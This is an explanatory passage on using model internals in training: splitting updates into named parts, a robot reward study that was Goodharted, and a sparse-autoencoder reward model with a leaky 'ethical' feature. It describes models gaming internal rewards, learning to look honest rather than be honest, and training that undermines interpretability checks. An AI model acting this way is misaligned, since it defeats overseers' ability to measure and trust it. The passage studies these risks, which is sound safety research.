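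One idea is to split each training update into named parts. Suppose the training data contains correct sums written in pirate slang, and an update would change a hidden state by (2, 3). If "arithmetic" is the direction (1, 0) and "pirate speech" is (0, 1), the update strengthens arithmetic by 2 and pirate speech by 3. Another language model could use these labels to select only the arithmetic part.

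McGrath warns that deleting the unwanted part works very poorly. The data still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns it in a later layer instead. He prefers methods that remove the reason to learn the behaviour. For example, developers can tell a model during training that a certain kind of cheating is allowed, so that cheating doesn't also teach it to disobey instructions.

Much of the public criticism concerned this wider plan. In the forum discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, one reply argued that choosing among the parts of an update would be safe only if developers could interpret all of them correctly, because otherwise the training pressure would move into the parts they didn't understand. The objection is serious because every method described so far leaves something unnamed. In Steerling-8B, for example, unwanted learning could move into the unknown units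 or the residual. The objection applies less directly to RLFR, which doesn't split updates.

The post *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* defends Goodfire's choice of topic and notes that several other safety groups have worked on it too. Its author is unsure whether such methods would be good for training the most advanced models, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. The post also argues that the near-term risk is small because the leading companies' training systems would be very difficult to adapt, although a reply questions this.

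Goodfire is fairly cautious about using these methods. McGrath wouldn't use them on a frontier model today because developers such as Anthropic want to use interpretability to test the finished model independently, and training on the same signals could make that test unreliable. His colleague Dan Balsam advises against using them to make a model less deceptive. Hallucination is a safer place to start because researchers can check the results against outside sources. It would be much harder to tell whether a model had become honest or had only learned to look honest.

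### A reward that rose without better results

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes an internal reward that failed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot, and found features related to the task, its current phase and whether the robot succeeded. Without training the robot's model further, they then had a program choose among possible sequences of movements by how strongly each activated the useful features.

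The program easily found movements with a much higher internal reward, but they didn't help the robot complete its task:

| How the robot's movements were chosen | Successes in four simulated trials |
|---|---|
| Original model | 4 |
| Researchers' own sampling program | 3 |
| Highest reward from the chosen features | 1 |
| Highest reward from random features | 1 |
| Random choice | 1 |

Four trials are too few to measure the size of the effect. Random choice did just as badly, so the study doesn't show that the internal reward made the robot worse than chance, and the procedure of choosing among sequences may have caused some of the failures. The study does show that a feature can be associated with success and easy to increase, even though increasing it doesn't make success more frequent.

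For example, a feature might respond when the robot's arm is near an object, which usually happens before a successful grasp. A robot that chooses movements to activate this feature could keep its arm near the object without ever closing the gripper.

Goodfire's probes were more likely to avoid this problem because they learned from hundreds of thousands of graded attempts at the task itself. The robotics features came from an autoencoder that wasn't trained to predict success, and a small pilot study linked them to it. A frozen copy wouldn't have helped the robot, since the researchers weren't changing the model. This suggests that developers should worry at least as much about whether a reward measures the right outcome as about whether a model can learn to evade it.

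### Reward models with readable parts

Most chatbots have already gone through reinforcement learning with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Its score normally comes without any explanation. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, presented at AAAI, built one whose score is a sum of named parts:

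reward = sum of (feature activation × feature weight)

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3, discarded the later layers and learned one weight for each feature from the preference data. GPT-4o then named the features based on texts that activated them. For example, a feature for harmful advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. This is essentially a concept layer for the reward, because the score depends only on these features.

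The 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models rank answers. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, and a conventional reward model trained on data from the same developers scored 71.8. Replacing the autoencoder's features with an untrained layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the features helped. Increasing the weight of a safety feature raised the rewards for safe answers to risky questions and left the other rewards mostly unchanged.

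The feature names still need checking. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations". The texts that activate it include a warning never to ask for passwords or similar information by email, but also the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A chatbot trained on this reward might learn to end every answer with a polite offer of help because the offer raises its ethics score. This is another example of leakage, and in a reward it could affect everything the chatbot writes.

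Zhang and colleagues tested the reward on ranking existing answers and didn't report training a chatbot on it, so we don't know whether this would happen. A developer could at least find the faulty feature and lower its weight before training. Goodfire's correction probe is harder to inspect because it combines thousands of unnamed numbers into a single score.
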